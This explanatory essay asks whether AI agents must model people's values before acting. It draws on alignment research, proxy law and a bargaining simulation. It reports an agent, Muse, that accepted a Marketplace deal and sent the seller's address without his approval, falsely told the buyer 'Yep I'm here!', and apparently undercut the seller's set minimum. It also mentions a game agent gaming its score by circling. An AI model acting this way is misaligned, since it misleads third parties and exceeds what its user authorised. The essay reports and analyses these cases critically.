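# Should an AI agent have to model people's values and norms before acting for them?

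## What the requirement says

The modelling requirement is the claim that an AI agent must estimate the values and norms of the people concerned before it acts for someone. It belongs to value alignment, the branch of AI research on making machines act in line with what people care about. Researchers first studied it with simulated players and imagined robots. It became a practical matter once companies gave the public access to agents that send messages and spend money, and in 2026 such agents reached a mass audience. Meta's agent Muse passed 10 million downloads within about two months of its September launch, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!*.

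A small sale that September illustrates the issue. Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, was selling a computer keyboard and let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings as an experiment. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse struck a deal on its own, agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address, all without Robb's knowledge. Screenshots in NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* show an asking price of 15 Canadian dollars. According to *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026), the buyer reached the building at about 9:15 in the evening and messaged several times. At 9:27 an automatic reply from Robb's account told him "Yep I'm here!", but nobody came down. Robb learned what had happened only after the buyer left at 9:38 and gave him a negative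 rating.

David Singleton of the Muse team wrote that in similar cases Meta had always found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission. Robb answered that Muse had not asked him about this sale until the buyer was already outside. *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, from the Czech technology site Smartmania, reports that Robb went through the records with Meta and found that he had chosen "Allow Always" over a one-time permission when Muse first asked to message Marketplace buyers. The messages followed a template that included a pickup address Robb had supplied. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before accepting a particular offer. Meta found no breach of the privacy rules he had set.

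To avoid falsely saying "I'm here", Muse needed to know only whether Robb was at home and the ordinary rule that a seller does not lie about it. An Associated Press report carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL adds that Muse seemed willing to sell another of Robb's items for $100 below the minimum he had set. To avoid that, it needed only to follow his instruction. The address is a harder case. Robb had put it in the template, so he did not object to buyers learning it, but he expected to approve the deal first, and the permission he had granted did not record that condition. Muse could have got this right by knowing that Robb in particular wants a say before strangers come to his door, by knowing that most people do, or by asking him.

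### The terms

A value is what a person finds important in life, stated broadly and applying across many situations. Someone who values fairness, for example, will care about it when splitting a bill, marking exams or taking turns at a game.

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform or avoid an action in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. In the paper's example, customers at a coffee counter get in line and expect everyone else to do the same, so queuing is a norm. Many of them also put milk in their coffee, but nobody demands that anyone else do so, so taking milk is a preference, however common it is. A preference is a person's ranking of particular outcomes, such as coffee with milk above coffee without,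 and other people need not share it.

Malle and colleagues write a norm as D(A, C), a number from 0 to 1 for an action A in a context C. Prohibited actions get 0, optional ones 0.5 and prescribed ones 1, with values in between for actions that people only suggest or frown upon. Norms depend heavily on context. When the researchers asked people which rules applied in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people named belonged to only one scene. Learning the norms of office email therefore teaches an agent little about how to sell a keyboard.

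Values and norms can also conflict within one person. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues, 2020) describes someone who works overtime because colleagues do, although it goes against that person's own values. Similarly, a seller might care a lot about privacy but still give out his address because sellers usually do for pickups. An agent that watched him do it could easily conclude that he does not mind.

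Unlike a chatbot, an agent acts. A chatbot can help draft an email. As Ortutay (2026) explains in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, an agent can in theory take in a colleague's message, work out what its user might want to say and send the answer itself. The user is the person the agent acts for, here Robb. An affected person is anyone whose interests the action touches, whether or not they use the agent, such as the buyer who stood outside a stranger's building for 23 minutes.

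A profile is a stored set of facts and inferences about one identifiable person. Personal agents are designed to build one. Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* describes a long-running record of the user's preferences and the kinds of task they hand over, and mentions that Instinct, a rival to Muse, keeps running notes from its conversations. Article 4(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy statute, defines profiling as any automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of an individual, in particular to analyse or predict their performance at work, economic situation, health, personal preferences, interests, reliability, behaviour, location or movements.

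That definition depends on the purpose of the processing, so profiling can take place even where nobody keeps a file. An agent that went through a seller's old messages to work out how he feels about strangers at his door would be profiling him in the GDPR's sense. This can be lawful, since the regulation sets conditions on profiling and does not ban it outright. In their simulation, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call the program that estimates a player's values the "Profiling Agent".

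### The argument in three steps

The same paper, the work of a group based mostly at Delft University of Technology, contains a compact argument for the requirement. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. An agent's decisions and actions should be in line with the values and norms of the people who have a stake in them.
2. Values and norms vary so much between persons and between cultures that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to write down precise rules for them in advance.
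3. So the agent must estimate them.

Hardly anyone rejects the first step, but it requires only that an agent act in line with people's values and norms. A vending machine that gives correct change acts in line with its customers' norms of honest dealing without having a model of anybody. To conclude that an agent must model people's values and norms, the argument needs the further premise that an agent facing situations its designers did not foresee cannot reliably act in line with them otherwise. This premise is reasonable for Muse, which can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate, but it becomes less convincing as the agent's job gets narrower.

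Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues qualify the second step themselves. They write that people have a common base system of values and that a person's values stay relatively stable over a lifetime. Stability strengthens the case for estimating those values, because an estimate that took some trouble to make will stay useful. The common base weakens the case, because a designer can write down beforehand whatever nearly everybody shares. Any engineer could have written the rule "do not tell a buyer that the seller is at home when he is out" before Muse shipped. The second step holds only for what remains after the designer has written down the shared values, and nobody has measured how much that is.

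The conclusion is stronger than the text leading up to it. In the introduction, the researchers call learning from behaviour "one approach" to the variety of human values, but in the discussion they write that agents "must be able to estimate" people's priorities. Asking people is at least one alternative to having a designer write everything down or a machine work everything out. The profiling program asks a player further questions when the player's conduct fits several explanations equally well, as it often does even in the paper's simple bargaining game. An agent that must be able to estimate someone's values also doesn't necessarily have to do so before every action. The full requirement is that an agent must model people's values and norms before it acts, and the three steps alone don't establish that.

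### Four choices that make it definite

Suppose that Meta's engineers accepted the argument. They still could not say whether Muse met the requirement until they had settled four things.

Anyone applying the requirement would need to decide whose values and norms count. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues don't give a single answer. They refer to "stakeholders" when they state the aim, to the humans an agent "interacts with" when they state what it needs to estimate, and to "a given person" when they discuss what a wrong estimate could do. In the keyboard sale, the given person is Robb. The people Muse interacted with include the buyer, and the stakeholders might include the neighbours, who have views about strangers at the entrance late in the evening. For Robb, Muse had a set of permissions, a template he had filled in and an open chat where it could ask him questions. It had only a few lines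 of haggling from the buyer and nothing from the neighbours. Yet few users would want an agent that knew nothing about anyone else, since some of its usefulness depends on that knowledge. For example, Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that the agent will remember friends' dietary restrictions before it sends out dinner invitations.

The norms an agent has to model could be those of the setting or those of the individual. Malle and colleagues locate norms in a community, so an agent could learn how people behave on Marketplace without knowing anything about Robb. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that a norm exists for a particular person when that person perceives that most others do the thing or expect it. On that view, two sellers on the same site can have different norms because they have dealt with different buyers, so the agent has to study each seller. Robb's wish to approve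 a pickup could fit either account. Muse broke a norm of the setting if most sellers expect to approve a pickup before their address goes out, but it missed something particular to Robb if many are happy to send the address with the first reply.

The third choice is how the agent learns. It can observe what people do, infer the values or norms that would explain their conduct, or ask. Observation presumes the least, but it misses a lot. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* points out that on a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many people stand in line for it, but only standing in line follows a norm. An observer who only counts how many people do each cannot tell which is the norm. Prohibitions are harder still, because a person who complies with one usually does nothing visible. A record of Robb's past sales would show when he gave out his address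 but not when he decided against it. Inference fills such gaps with guesses. Asking can also go wrong, as it did when Muse asked Robb about sending messages. He answered "Allow Always", and the answer came to cover disclosing his address and accepting an offer. An agent that asks has to word the question so that the person understands what a yes will allow.

Last, the engineers would have to say at what stakes the duty begins. An agent would be useless if it investigated its user's values before renaming a file, and dangerous if it never investigated them at all. Meta already sets a threshold of this kind for permissions, though not for knowledge of values. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), purchases need the user's approval every time, while for other tasks the user may let Muse proceed without asking and may choose how long the permission lasts. The reason for not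 always asking is sound. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports executives' concern that people who have to approve every small action start approving by reflex, which undermines the safeguard. But Meta's threshold sorts actions by type, so it can miss a routine action with serious consequences. In the keyboard sale, a template reply to a Marketplace buyer, which is about as routine as an action gets, brought a stranger to someone's home at night. To apply a threshold based on stakes, the agent would have to consider what a message commits the user to. For that it needs some idea of what the user would mind, which is part of what the requirement was supposed to supply.

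The requirement can be modest or enormous, depending on these choices. At the modest end, before an agent does something hard to undo, it asks its own user what they want in that case. Muse could have met that standard by sending Robb one message, and it promised to do much the same after he told it never to agree to a pickup without checking with him first. At the far end, the agent infers the personal values and norms of everyone an action might affect before taking any action.

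The profiling objection applies to the most demanding version of the requirement. To estimate what people value, an agent must gather facts about their conduct and infer things that many of them would rather keep private. It would have to do this even to people like Robb's buyer, who never chose to use Muse and could not reliably tell which messages on his screen a person had written.

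## Why acting for someone calls for knowing what they value

An agent needs a good reason to gather facts about people's lives. One possible reason is alignment, because an agent that ignores people's values will serve the wrong ends. A second is representation, because whoever decides for another person should decide as that person would. A third is respect, because helping people means serving their ends rather than the helper's. All three support having the agent know something about its user, but they have different implications for how much it has to know, whether it may guess, and whether it owes anything similar to people other than the user.

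### Serving the right ends

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the DeepMind researcher Iason Gabriel considers six answers to the question of what AI should be aligned with, beginning with instructions. An agent that follows instructions literally can ruin the person it serves, as King Midas found when everything he touched turned to gold. Similarly, an agent trained to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners steered its boat in endless circles, scoring highly without finishing the race.

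Following the user's intentions would avoid such blunders, but people form intentions on bad information, and some intend harm. An agent can observe revealed preferences, the ones a person's behaviour shows, but these include addictions and spite. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have had few opportunities may come to want less than they deserve. An agent could instead follow the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, but a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. It could promote the person's interests, such as health, security and education, but theft is sometimes in a person's interest. Gabriel settles on values, meaning principles about what the agent morally ought to do. These can leave room for the user's direction and still set limits on it.

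Gabriel's discussion of intentions matters most here. It offers some support for the premise missing from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' argument, that an agent has to estimate people's values in unforeseen situations. A request leaves a lot unsaid, and an agent may need to understand people's preferences and values to fill in the rest. A very fast agent also cannot wait for direction at every step, so it has to make sound decisions by default. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that organisations increasingly use AI systems for consequential decisions, and that these systems have considerable freedom in how they carry them out.

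None of this shows that an agent needs to study individuals. Gabriel himself thinks the central problem is that people disagree about values, so someone has to find principles they can all regard as fair. An agent could follow such principles while knowing very little about the person it acts for. He also warns that studying what people do cannot show what an agent ought to do, since people can be mistaken. Even a perfect model of a user's values would not settle what the agent ought to do.

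An agent can have values without estimating anybody's. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, Osman and colleagues, 2023) proposes a design in which a human designer gives the agent its values as goals. Equality might become a goal about the distribution of wealth, which the agent measures with the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. A threshold then sets how much inequality there can be before the agent acts. The paper leaves open how the designer should find out which values to use, and from whom. A designer who gave a selling agent the goal of protecting privacy would face the same difficulty, because sellers disagree about how much privacy they would give up for a quick sale.

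*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects an individual's preferences as the target of alignment, because preferences change over time and vary between contexts, and people often have no settled preference between two very different options. The paper allows that an agent can safely learn preferences for a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people usually know how they would trade quality against cost. For anything broader, the researchers want the agent to meet the standards of its social role. A general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would, by standards negotiated among everyone with a stake in the matter.

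A good assistant, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it, understands the values of the person it helps and sometimes puts them ahead of that person's immediate request. It can't do that without some idea of what those values are, and the researchers accept that such systems "still have to learn the preference of each user they assist". The role changes how an assistant should use that knowledge. The assistant should not assume that a preference from one context carries over to another, and when a choice is hard it should help the person decide rather than pick the "best" option itself.

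Even for agents with broad jobs, the alignment argument for modeling people's values depends on results. If Muse had handled every sale well by following a few sensible rules, its ignorance of Robb would raise no alignment objection. Anyone who objects to the ignorance itself needs an argument about what it means to act in another person's name.

### Deciding as the person would

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that people entitled to use an online service should ordinarily be able to do so through an agent. They rely on an old idea about delegation, that an authorised delegate needs no entitlement of its own because the principal, the person who appointed it, is exercising their own entitlement through it.

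The researchers want to stop websites from blocking agents. They don't derive a duty to know the user's values, but their account of delegation suggests one. If an agent is only exercising its user's entitlements, then the deals it makes are the user's deals. Robb, for example, was the one who got the negative rating. A door key also exercises its owner's entitlement without having to know the owner's values, but an agent chooses among offers and weighs one consideration against another. When it does so in someone's name, its choices ought to be ones that person would recognise as their own.

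Human proxies have been in this position for a long time, and two bodies of law set out what they have to find out.

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs decisions in England and Wales for people who cannot decide for themselves because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Others must first assume that the person can decide and take all practicable steps to help them do so. An unwise decision does not by itself show that someone is unable to decide. A proxy may decide only when help has failed, and must then do so in the person's best interests.

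Section 4(6) requires the proxy to consider, "so far as is reasonably ascertainable", the person's past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence their decision. Anything relevant the person wrote down while still capable deserves particular attention. Where practicable and appropriate, the proxy must also consult carers and anyone the person has named. The proxy asks them what would be best for the person, not what they want themselves.

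A proxy who can find out very little still has to decide. Under section 4(9) of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, it is enough that they have taken the required steps and reasonably believe the decision is in the person's best interests. According to the government's explanatory notes, consultation may be impossible in an emergency and might not be appropriate for every small choice, such as whether to watch television. But it is required where a series of minor decisions adds up to a significant one. Designers of agents could borrow that rule, because an agent with standing permission to answer buyers can send many messages that hardly matter individually but together commit the seller to a great deal.

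According to the same notes, the Act's best interests test is objective. The proxy balances all the relevant factors, with none taking priority in advance, rather than applying "substituted judgement", which means deciding as the person would have wanted. Official guidance for practitioners leans further towards the person. In *Quality statement 4*, NICE, which sets standards for health and social care in England, asks them to ensure that a decision reflects the person's wishes, feelings, values and beliefs as far as reasonably practicable. Under both the Act and the guidance, a proxy fails in the duty by never asking what the person valued, but may still fulfil it after asking and deciding differently.

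Unlike the people in these cases, Robb could have answered a message. The nearest parallel to his situation in the Act is the lasting power of attorney, a document in which one person, the donor, gives another, the attorney, authority over the donor's property or welfare. An attorney for property can act while the donor is still capable, and the duties of section 4 also apply to the attorney. The donor can write conditions into the document, which Robb did not do in his standing permission, and can revoke the power at any time while capable. An attorney may make gifts to a charity that the donor might have been expected to support, but only of a reasonable size given the donor's estate. The attorney therefore needs to know the donor, but cannot exceed that limit however generous they believe the donor to be. An AI system could not hold such a power, because an attorney must be an adult or,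 for property only, a trust corporation.

Investment advice is closer to what commercial agents do. The EU directive MiFID II regulates firms that advise clients or manage their money. Under Article 25, how much a firm must find out about a client depends on how much of the decision the firm makes.

| Service | What the firm must find out | If the information is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice, or managing a client's portfolio | Knowledge and experience; finances, including ability to bear losses; aims, including tolerance of risk | The firm may not recommend anything |
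| Other services, where the client chooses the product | Knowledge and experience | The firm must warn that it cannot tell whether the product is appropriate |
| Carrying out a client's own order for a simple product | Nothing | The firm must have told the client that it makes no such check |

The ban on recommending anything without the information comes from the regulation that implements the directive, which the UK has kept in amended form as *SECTION 3 Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*. The regulation explicitly gives a firm that advises through software the same responsibility to assess the client as a firm that employs people to advise. The firm must ask questions that clients are likely to understand, look out for obvious inaccuracies in the answers, and tell clients that it is asking so that it can act in their best interest. The duty remains even when clients don't want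 to reveal their finances in full. ESMA's answer about such clients, *Disclosure of information by the client on his/her financial situation* (2016), begins by repeating that the firm must collect all the necessary information.

The EU is revising these rules. Matheson's *The Retail Investment Strategy* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, endorsed the final text in June. FinTech Global's *EU deal tightens retail investment rules to protect consumers* says assessments will have to rest on "proportionate and necessary information", a phrase that requires advisers to ask for information but limits what they may ask for. The law firm Linklaters expects most of the changes to apply from around the second quarter of 2029.

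The two laws treat missing information in opposite ways, with good reason. A doctor with an unconscious patient has to decide, because leaving the patient untreated is also a decision, whereas an adviser can recommend nothing. An agent selling a keyboard is nearly always in the adviser's position. A late reply might lose its user a buyer, but that is much less serious than a stranger at the door. The table also suggests when the duty should begin. An agent that buys the exact item its user named is carrying out an order and doesn't need a model of the user, but one that decides which offer to accept is managing something on the user's behalf and should know what the user wants.

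Neither law requires a proxy to learn the personal values of everyone a decision might affect. Representing a user gives an agent a reason to learn that user's values, but not the buyer's.

### How often proxies get it right

The value of a duty to decide as someone would have decided depends on how well people can carry it out. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of this ability. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical medical scenarios, and their surrogates, the people who would decide for them, tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the predictions were right 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

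Surrogates were wrong about a third of the time, though they had often spent decades with the patient. Those whom the patients had chosen did no better than others, and neither did those who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand. The review therefore gives little support to the idea that the surrogates who failed hardly knew the patient's views. The scenarios were hypothetical, however, so the patients' own answers may be an imperfect guide to what they would want once they were ill.

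This counts against any view on which a proxy may act only if it can predict correctly. Few people would conclude that families should stop trying, or that hospitals should ignore them. The Mental Capacity Act is easier to satisfy, since it requires only reasonable effort and a reasonable belief. Accuracy also isn't the only reason to let a husband or wife decide, because many patients want their spouse to do it. That reason doesn't apply to an AI agent, which people use to save time. If it guesses badly about what they want, they have little reason to use it.

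A machine might predict an incapacitated patient's wishes better than a relative could. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor" that would estimate those wishes from surveys of people with similar characteristics, such as age and sex. Nathaniel Sharadin objected in *Patient Preference Predictors and the Problem of Naked Statistical Evidence* (2018) that such evidence concerns the group and not the patient. Courts are reluctant to convict a defendant merely because most people in the same situation were guilty, and a patient might similarly complain about being treated as a typical 70-year-old.

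Earp and colleagues (2024) tried to answer that complaint in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They suggested fine-tuning a large language model (training an existing model further) on material specific to one patient, such as the patient's own writing and earlier treatment decisions. Doctors or relatives could then ask the model what the patient would choose. Earp and colleagues argue that because the material comes from the patient, the prediction would be closer to the patient's own reasons and values, and possibly more accurate.

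The proposal partly answers Sharadin's complaint, but it has its own problems. Most people write very little about ventilators or feeding tubes, so the model would have to work from emails and posts on other subjects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against this kind of extrapolation from one context to another. A fluent model may also produce convincing reasons that the patient never had, and a grieving family would find this hard to notice. It is also unclear what authority a prediction has. Even a correct prediction that someone would refuse a treatment is not a refusal, because the person hasn't decided anything. Defenders can reply that the same is true of a daughter's guess, and that patients could consent to the predictor in advance, as they can appoint a surrogate.

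Earp and colleagues argued that the model is feasible because language models have advanced, but they did not report a trial on patients. A fair trial would compare the model with relatives on the same patients and scenarios. It would also need to report separate results for patients with unusual wishes, because a model can score well on average by predicting what most people want. These patients most need a proxy whose decisions reflect their own values.

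We would learn little about everyday agents even from a successful trial. The predictor is attractive because the patient can't answer, but most users can, usually within minutes. An agent that infers what it could have asked risks error for the sake of convenience. Small decisions do have the advantage that a user can correct the agent after the first bad sale, while the surrogates in these studies were predicting choices that a patient may face only once.

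### Serving the person's own ends

The argument from respect starts from Kant's idea that treating people as ends in themselves means adopting their ends as our own, as far as possible. Someone who gives a friend the holiday he would have enjoyed himself is generous, but he hasn't helped her with anything she was trying to do. To help her, he would have had to know or ask what she was trying to do.

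This differs from representation because it applies even when nobody is acting in the person's name. It also rules out some conduct that alignment permits. Suppose an agent used methods that Robb finds shabby to negotiate a much better price than he could have got himself. The result might well be in his interest, but he could still object that the agent had pursued money on his behalf when he cared more about being a decent seller. He would have the same objection if the agent had put its maker's commercial aims ahead of his, however pleasant the outcome.

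But respecting someone often means asking them what they want, and it does not obviously require a model of them. The Mental Capacity Act puts helping people to decide ahead of deciding for them, and it requires a proxy to involve the person as far as reasonably practicable even when they cannot decide alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise describe a good assistant as one that leaves hard choices to the user. If an agent worked out Robb's attitude to strangers from his old messages and acted on it, it might get the answer right and still annoy him, because he regards the decision as his to make.

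But an agent can't ask about everything, so it needs at least a rough idea of which matters its user cares about. Respect therefore gives the agent reason to learn something about the user's values, mostly so that it can tell when to stop and ask. It gives the agent much less reason to learn about other people's values. Muse had no duty to advance the buyer's goals, and owed him only honest dealing and some care not to waste his evening.

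### Scanlon's objection

All this assumes that what we owe people depends on what they value. In *Preference and Urgency*, T. M. Scanlon (1975) argues that it often doesn't. He imagines a man willing to go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Though the man wants the monument more than food, Scanlon says this doesn't necessarily give him as strong a claim to others' help with the monument as he would have to their help in getting enough to eat. We judge how urgent a person's claim is by a standard that doesn't depend on that person's tastes and interests.

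Scanlon's explanation for this is that people whose preferences differ still have to justify their claims to one another, so they need a standard they can all accept. Strength of desire is a poor standard because it would entitle touchy and demanding people to more than everyone else.

The objection is serious when applied to agents. On this view, an agent should protect the interests nearly everyone recognises, such as safety, health, money and honest treatment, and leave personal values alone. Muse would not have needed to know anything about Robb to see that a home address calls for care. Gabriel's discussion lends the objection some support, since he notes that people disagree about well-being less than one might expect and that lists of basic human capabilities have gained some acceptance across cultures.

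One reply is that Scanlon's example concerns a claim on strangers, and a user's agent is not a stranger. If the devout man has engaged an agent to order stone for his monument, it would be absurd for the agent to order groceries because food is more urgent. By taking the job, the agent has agreed to serve his project. Similarly, under MiFID II, a client's aims guide the adviser's recommendation, whether or not anyone else shares them, while the firm checks separately that the client can afford the possible losses. That shared standard rules out some recommendations, but the adviser still needs the client's aims to choose among the rest.

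An agent also needs details about the individual to apply shared standards. Nearly everyone agrees that religious observance matters to those who practise it, but an agent choosing what to serve a particular dinner guest still has to know which foods that guest avoids. Even on Scanlon's view, the agent has to learn something about the individual, though much less than a model of values would contain, because it needs the dietary rule but not the beliefs behind it.

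Autonomy is among the interests that people share, and Gabriel lists it as one of the usual components of well-being. Someone who has no say over who comes to his door is worse off by a standard that his neighbours would accept too. A defender of the modelling requirement might cite this, but it mainly supports giving him a say, which an agent can do by sending him a message.

The objection largely succeeds for affected people who are not users. The lie about being at home and the pointless trip wronged the buyer by anyone's standard, and knowing his outlook on life would not have helped Muse avoid either. Better models also wouldn't settle conflicts between people. Even if an agent knew exactly how much a neighbour hates having strangers in the building, it wouldn't know how far that dislike should count against Robb's wish to sell a keyboard. To decide that, it needs a standard that Robb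 and the neighbour could both accept, as Scanlon says.

The harder cases involve people whom an ordinary action would hurt unusually badly. If an agent passes on the address of a woman who has fled a violent partner, it puts her in danger, and no general rule about addresses would reveal how much. Her claim is urgent by a standard everyone shares, but an agent can see that only if it knows her circumstances. With that knowledge, it could protect her without estimating what she values.

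## How an agent estimates a person's values and norms

Nobody can observe a value directly, so an agent must infer a person's values and norms from a record of what they did and perhaps what they said. Usually several explanations fit the same record. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who made the three-step argument for the modelling requirement, studied this ambiguity in a game small enough to write out in full.

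### A game with two values and one norm

In the ultimatum game, a proposer demands part of a sum of money and leaves the rest to a responder. If the responder accepts, each player gets their share, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people refuse offers as high as 40% of the total, so they evidently care about fairness too. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had 16 proposers and 16 responders play 20 rounds, with 1,000 units to divide and a new anonymous partner each time.

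All the players are computer simulations. Each proposer has two fixed traits. The first is how much more it values wealth than fairness, which determines its value demand, the amount it would ask for if it followed only its own values. Value demands range from 500, an equal split, for a proposer that cares a lot about fairness, to 1,000 for the greediest. The second trait is a weight, w, between 0 and 1, for how far the proposer follows its own values rather than the norm.

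The norm demand is the amount the proposer thinks responders expect it to ask for. The proposer never sees another proposer play, so it estimates this amount from responders' replies. It takes the midpoint between the highest demand anyone has accepted and the lowest anyone has refused. For example, if responders accepted 500 and refused 700, the norm demand is 600. If responders have only accepted, the proposer uses the midpoint between the highest accepted demand and the full 1,000, and if they have only refused, it uses the midpoint between the lowest refused demand and 500.

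The proposer then combines the two amounts:

demand = w × value demand + (1 − w) × norm demand

A proposer with a w of 1 ignores the norm, and one with a w of 0 ignores its own values.

The formula behind the value demand comes from *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation* (Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker, 2019), which measures how far a result satisfies fairness as 1 − |0.5P − r| / 0.5P, where P is the total and r is what the player gets. This equals 1 for an equal split and 0 when one player takes everything. Equation (2) of the later paper leaves out the "1 −" by mistake, so unequal splits score higher than equal ones. Taken literally, the equation gives every proposer a value demand of 1,000, however much the proposer cares about fairness. The published version of the paper by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues has the same error.

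The simulation itself probably used the correct formula. Its proposers asked for 558 on average in the first round, close to the 562 that people ask for, which is hard to explain if every proposer's values favored taking everything. The number of combinations the researchers searched also suggests this. With the "1 −" restored, the value demand rises from 500 to 1,000 as the difference in importance between wealth and fairness goes from about −0.12 to 1.79. That range contains 192 settings in steps of 0.01. Multiplying these by the 101 possible weights gives 19,392 combinations, exactly the number in the paper, although the paper gives the lower limit as −0.15.

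### Working backwards from the demands

A profiling program estimates the two traits from the demands and the replies. Using the rule that proposers follow, it calculates what the proposer would have demanded in every round under each of the 19,392 possible combinations of the traits. It then keeps the combination whose predicted demands are closest on average to the real ones, though several often tie.

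Suppose the norm demand is 600 and a proposer asks for 650. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

| Value demand | w | Demand when the norm demand is 600 | Demand when the norm demand is 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.5 | 650 | 700 |
| 650 | 1 | 650 | 650 |
| 800 | 0.25 | 650 | 725 |

While the norm demand stays at 600, a slightly greedy proposer, with a value demand of 650, who does not care what others expect behaves the same as a far greedier one, with a value demand of 800, who mostly conforms. If an agent bargained for a proposer who behaved this way in a market where the norm demand was 700, it would ask for 650, 700 or 725, depending on how it had explained the proposer's behavior.

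Any combination of w and value demand fits if w × (value demand − 600) = 50. More rounds at the same norm demand wouldn't narrow this down. But if the norm demand rises by 100, the proposer's demand rises by (1 − w) × 100, so the program can work out w and then the value demand. The program therefore needs varied norm demands more than a long record. These changes become rarer as the game goes on, because the norm demand moves only when a responder accepts more, or refuses less, than anyone before. Players also deal in whole units, so rounding hides small differences between combinations. If a proposer follows only the norm, the program can't learn anything about its values, because all 192 settings fit its behaviour equally well.

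The results of 100 simulated games support this. When the program had seen only a few rounds, an average of 69.2 combinations led to the same demand. After ten rounds, 57.4% of the estimates were unique, and with longer records the share rose only to about 60%.

The researchers then let the profiling program take the responder's place in a side game, where it could question the proposer without affecting the proposer's later play. They tried two methods. In the exploring method, the program asks what the proposer would demand next, then accepts or refuses to move the norm demand to a new value. For example, it might accept a higher demand than any responder had accepted before, then ask again. In the counterfactual method, the program returns to a past round and asks what the proposer would demand next if the responder had given the opposite reply. It chooses the round where that reply would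 have changed the norm demand most.

| Method, after ten observed rounds | Unique estimates | Extra interactions, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 57.4% | none |
| Exploring | 86.7% | 8.2 |
| Counterfactual questions | 83.5% | 1.8 |

Fewer than two well-chosen questions worked almost as well as eight rounds of exploring. Observation predicted a proposer's behaviour very accurately but was a poor way to learn what the proposer cared about. In all three cases, the typical error in the predicted demand was less than a tenth of a unit out of 1,000. A developer who tested such a program only on how well it predicted familiar behaviour therefore could not tell whether it had found the right explanation.

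No humans took part in the study. The simulated proposers followed exactly the rule that the program assumed, they had only two values, and their traits never changed. People would probably be harder to estimate because the questioner would not know how they decide. The researchers acknowledge that people would struggle with counterfactual questions, because they would have to remember what they had thought normal at a particular moment. The simulated players also drifted from the human data used to calibrate them. By the tenth round they demanded 647 on average, whereas people demanded 584.

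The share of unique estimates may also overstate how well the method works. The paper gives the average weight as −0.6, but a weight cannot be below 0. Mercuur and colleagues had found a nearly identical figure, −0.55, for the difference in importance between wealth and fairness, so the labels of the two traits were probably swapped. If so, about two-thirds of the simulated proposers cared enough about fairness to have a value demand of exactly 500. Their play could not show how much more they cared about fairness than that demand required. The search did not count this as ambiguity because it did not go below the point where the trait stops affecting behaviour.

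It is also uncertain whether an agent should model a person as following values or norms. Mercuur and colleagues compared several kinds of simulated player with 5,950 demands and replies by people. In the first round, players that followed only their values demanded 561 on average and accepted 82% of the time, close to people's 562 and 81%. But the average demand still matched when as many as half of the players followed only norms. The researchers therefore could not tell from the demands how many people act on their values and how many on norms, let alone which a given person does. The same paper cites reviews that found a consistent but weak link between people's values and their actions, so a single action is only slight evidence of a value.

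An agent can measure norms more directly. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) studies language models that play such games on someone's behalf. It uses a standard procedure in which people rate how appropriate various actions would be, and the most common rating counts as the norm. An agent could learn from such a survey what most people expect, but not what one person believes most people expect, and that belief drives the proposers in the simulation.

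### Telling wants from mistakes

The profiling program had a great advantage because it had an accurate model of how its subjects turned values into decisions. People forget things, misjudge odds and give in to temptation, and no agent has a formula for when they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that without some assumption about how a person's values lead to decisions, behaviour alone puts no limit on what that person might want.

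Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as having two components. A reward function scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. A planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's good sense, biases and blunders. An observer sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume perfect knowledge of that behaviour, so the observer can already predict what the person would do in every situation and would learn nothing from watching longer.

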